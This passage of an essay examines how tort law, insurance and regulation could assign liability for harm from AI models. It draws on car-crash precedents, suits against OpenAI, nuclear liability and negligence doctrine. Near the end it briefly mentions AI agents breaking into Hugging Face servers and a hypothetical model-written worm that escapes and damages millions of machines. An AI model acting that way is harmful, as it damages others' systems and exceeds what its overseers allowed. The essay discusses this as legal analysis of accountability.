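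Several companies may also be involved in a single injury. One trains a model, another adapts it, and a third builds it into a product. A hospital then gives the product to a nurse, who decides whether to follow its advice. Each can blame the next, as Litton blamed Ford after Robert Williams died. Under a rule like Florida's, a patient may have to sue all of them and will lose whatever share falls on a company that has gone bankrupt. The EU handles this better by letting the patient claim the full sum from any liable company.

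Liability is even harder to assign when a third party uses AI to commit a crime. US courts tend to excuse a defendant if the criminal's intervention was unforeseeable. Developers will struggle to argue this because they have published many warnings about misuse of their own models. The complaint against OpenAI, for example, alleges that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for almost a decade. Using such warnings as evidence could discourage other developers from publishing their concerns. Even foreseeable misuse doesn't always lead to liability, since some states have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for it.

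Lawsuits over stolen cars are a closer precedent for AI-assisted crime than lawsuits over accidents. Hyundai and Kia sold millions of cars in the United States without immobilizers, devices that prevent a car from starting without the right key. After videos showing how to steal the cars spread online, cities sued the companies over the resulting thefts and crashes, and in 2023 a federal judge let much of their case proceed. The cities argued that a cheap and widely used safeguard would have stopped most of the thieves. A victim of AI-assisted crime could make the same argument against a developer that omitted a safeguard others use, but would have to show that the criminal couldn't have switched to an open-weight model.

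Governments are already suing OpenAI over this kind of harm. British Columbia sued over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. At least eight US states sued before California did, over what they call dangerous advice and harm to children. PPC Land (2026) reported in June that Florida's claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, include negligence and strict liability. The state's attorney general also wants to hold Altman personally liable.

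A month later, the same office asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict against Tesla, arguing that excessive punitive damages deter innovation. The two positions are consistent if Florida believes McGee alone caused the crash, but OpenAI's lawyers may well quote the Tesla brief.

### Harm too large to pay for

Nearly every US state requires drivers to carry liability insurance, and California requires companies that operate automated vehicles to show that they can pay at least $5 million in damages. No US law requires frontier developers to insure against harm from their models. Some insurers have moved to limit their coverage of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

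Insurers can price car crashes because there are millions of them each year and none is large enough to ruin a big insurer. An AI catastrophe would be rare and enormous, and the damages could exceed the developer's worth. The developer therefore has less incentive to be careful, and victims are less likely to be compensated. Suppose a $1 billion precaution would cut the risk of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. It would prevent $10 billion in expected harm, more than it costs, so Learned Hand's test calls for it. But a company worth $50 billion can lose no more than that in court, so the precaution would reduce its expected loss by only $500 million, half of what the precaution costs.

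Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts deal with this through punitive damages in smaller cases. If an AI system causes a modest injury but could easily have caused a disaster, the award would reflect the risk the developer took as well as the harm. Courts would then have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen. The caps at issue in *Benavides* would also keep these awards small, because they limit punitive damages to three times the victim's loss.

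*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) looks for lessons in nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity rather than cars. It describes the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits liability for a nuclear accident to the insurance available to the industry. Reactor operators share the cost above a certain level, and together they could pay about $16 billion. Victims would get money quickly, but the cap does not limit the damage itself. Nuclear operators also remain liable for harm by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, and the paper proposes that AI developers have similar responsibility for misuse.

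A common fund would be harder to set up for AI because only a few frontier developers could pay into it, compared with more than 90 US reactors. A developer with good safeguards would also object to paying for harm caused by a careless rival. But that objection would give members a reason to inspect one another, which could help while government inspectors are scarce.

### Whether existing negligence law is enough

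Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary safety standards already have legal force in the United States. Their main precedent is a 1932 case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver, which could have warned its crew of bad weather. Most tugs had none, but the court found the owner at fault because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Courts therefore judge companies by which precautions are reasonable, even if few companies take them. On this view, a court could judge a developer by the *AI Risk Management Framework*, voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST, even if the developer had never agreed to follow it.

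The tugboat case is a good answer to a company's defense that its competitors have the same problem. It is weaker support for the claim about voluntary standards, because the court went beyond the industry's custom and did not enforce a written standard. A standard is also useful in court only if someone can tell whether a company broke it. An engineer can measure whether a robot arm kept to the speed limit in the old R15.06 standard. The guidance in NIST's framework to identify and manage risks is so general that a developer can usually claim to have followed it. A company's own safety policy may be more specific, and California accuses OpenAI of breaking its own policy.

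van der Merwe and colleagues accept that ignoring industry standards is strong evidence of negligence. They still regard tort law as secondary and would choose regulation if they could have only one. Damages can't deter a harm that would bankrupt the defendant, and some harms, such as interference in an election, don't involve the injuries or property damage that courts usually compensate. Lawsuits are slow, and because most end in settlements, they produce few rulings for other companies to follow. By the time of the *Benavides* verdict, the car was six years old. An AI model might be several generations out of date.

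Van der Merwe and colleagues do see advantages in keeping tort law alongside regulation. A company would have to lobby many courts to get the favorable treatment it might win from one agency, and juries can consider precautions that no regulator has thought of. Until Congress passes something like the FRONTIER Act, lawsuits also fill part of the gap in federal law. For these reasons, they advise legislators to be cautious about letting companies escape liability by complying with regulations.

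Their case for putting regulation first is more convincing, largely because someone usually has to be harmed before anyone can sue for negligence. In one of their hypothetical cases from 2024, which resembles the Hugging Face break-in, researchers testing a model's abilities have it write a computer worm that escapes and damages millions of machines. The developer could face huge claims. The agents in the actual break-in did far less damage, so a negligence suit by Hugging Face might recover little more than the cost of investigating the attack and securing its servers. But a regulator can respond to the danger an incident reveals, as California's DMV did when it took Waymo off the freeways before any Waymo car had hit a construction worker.
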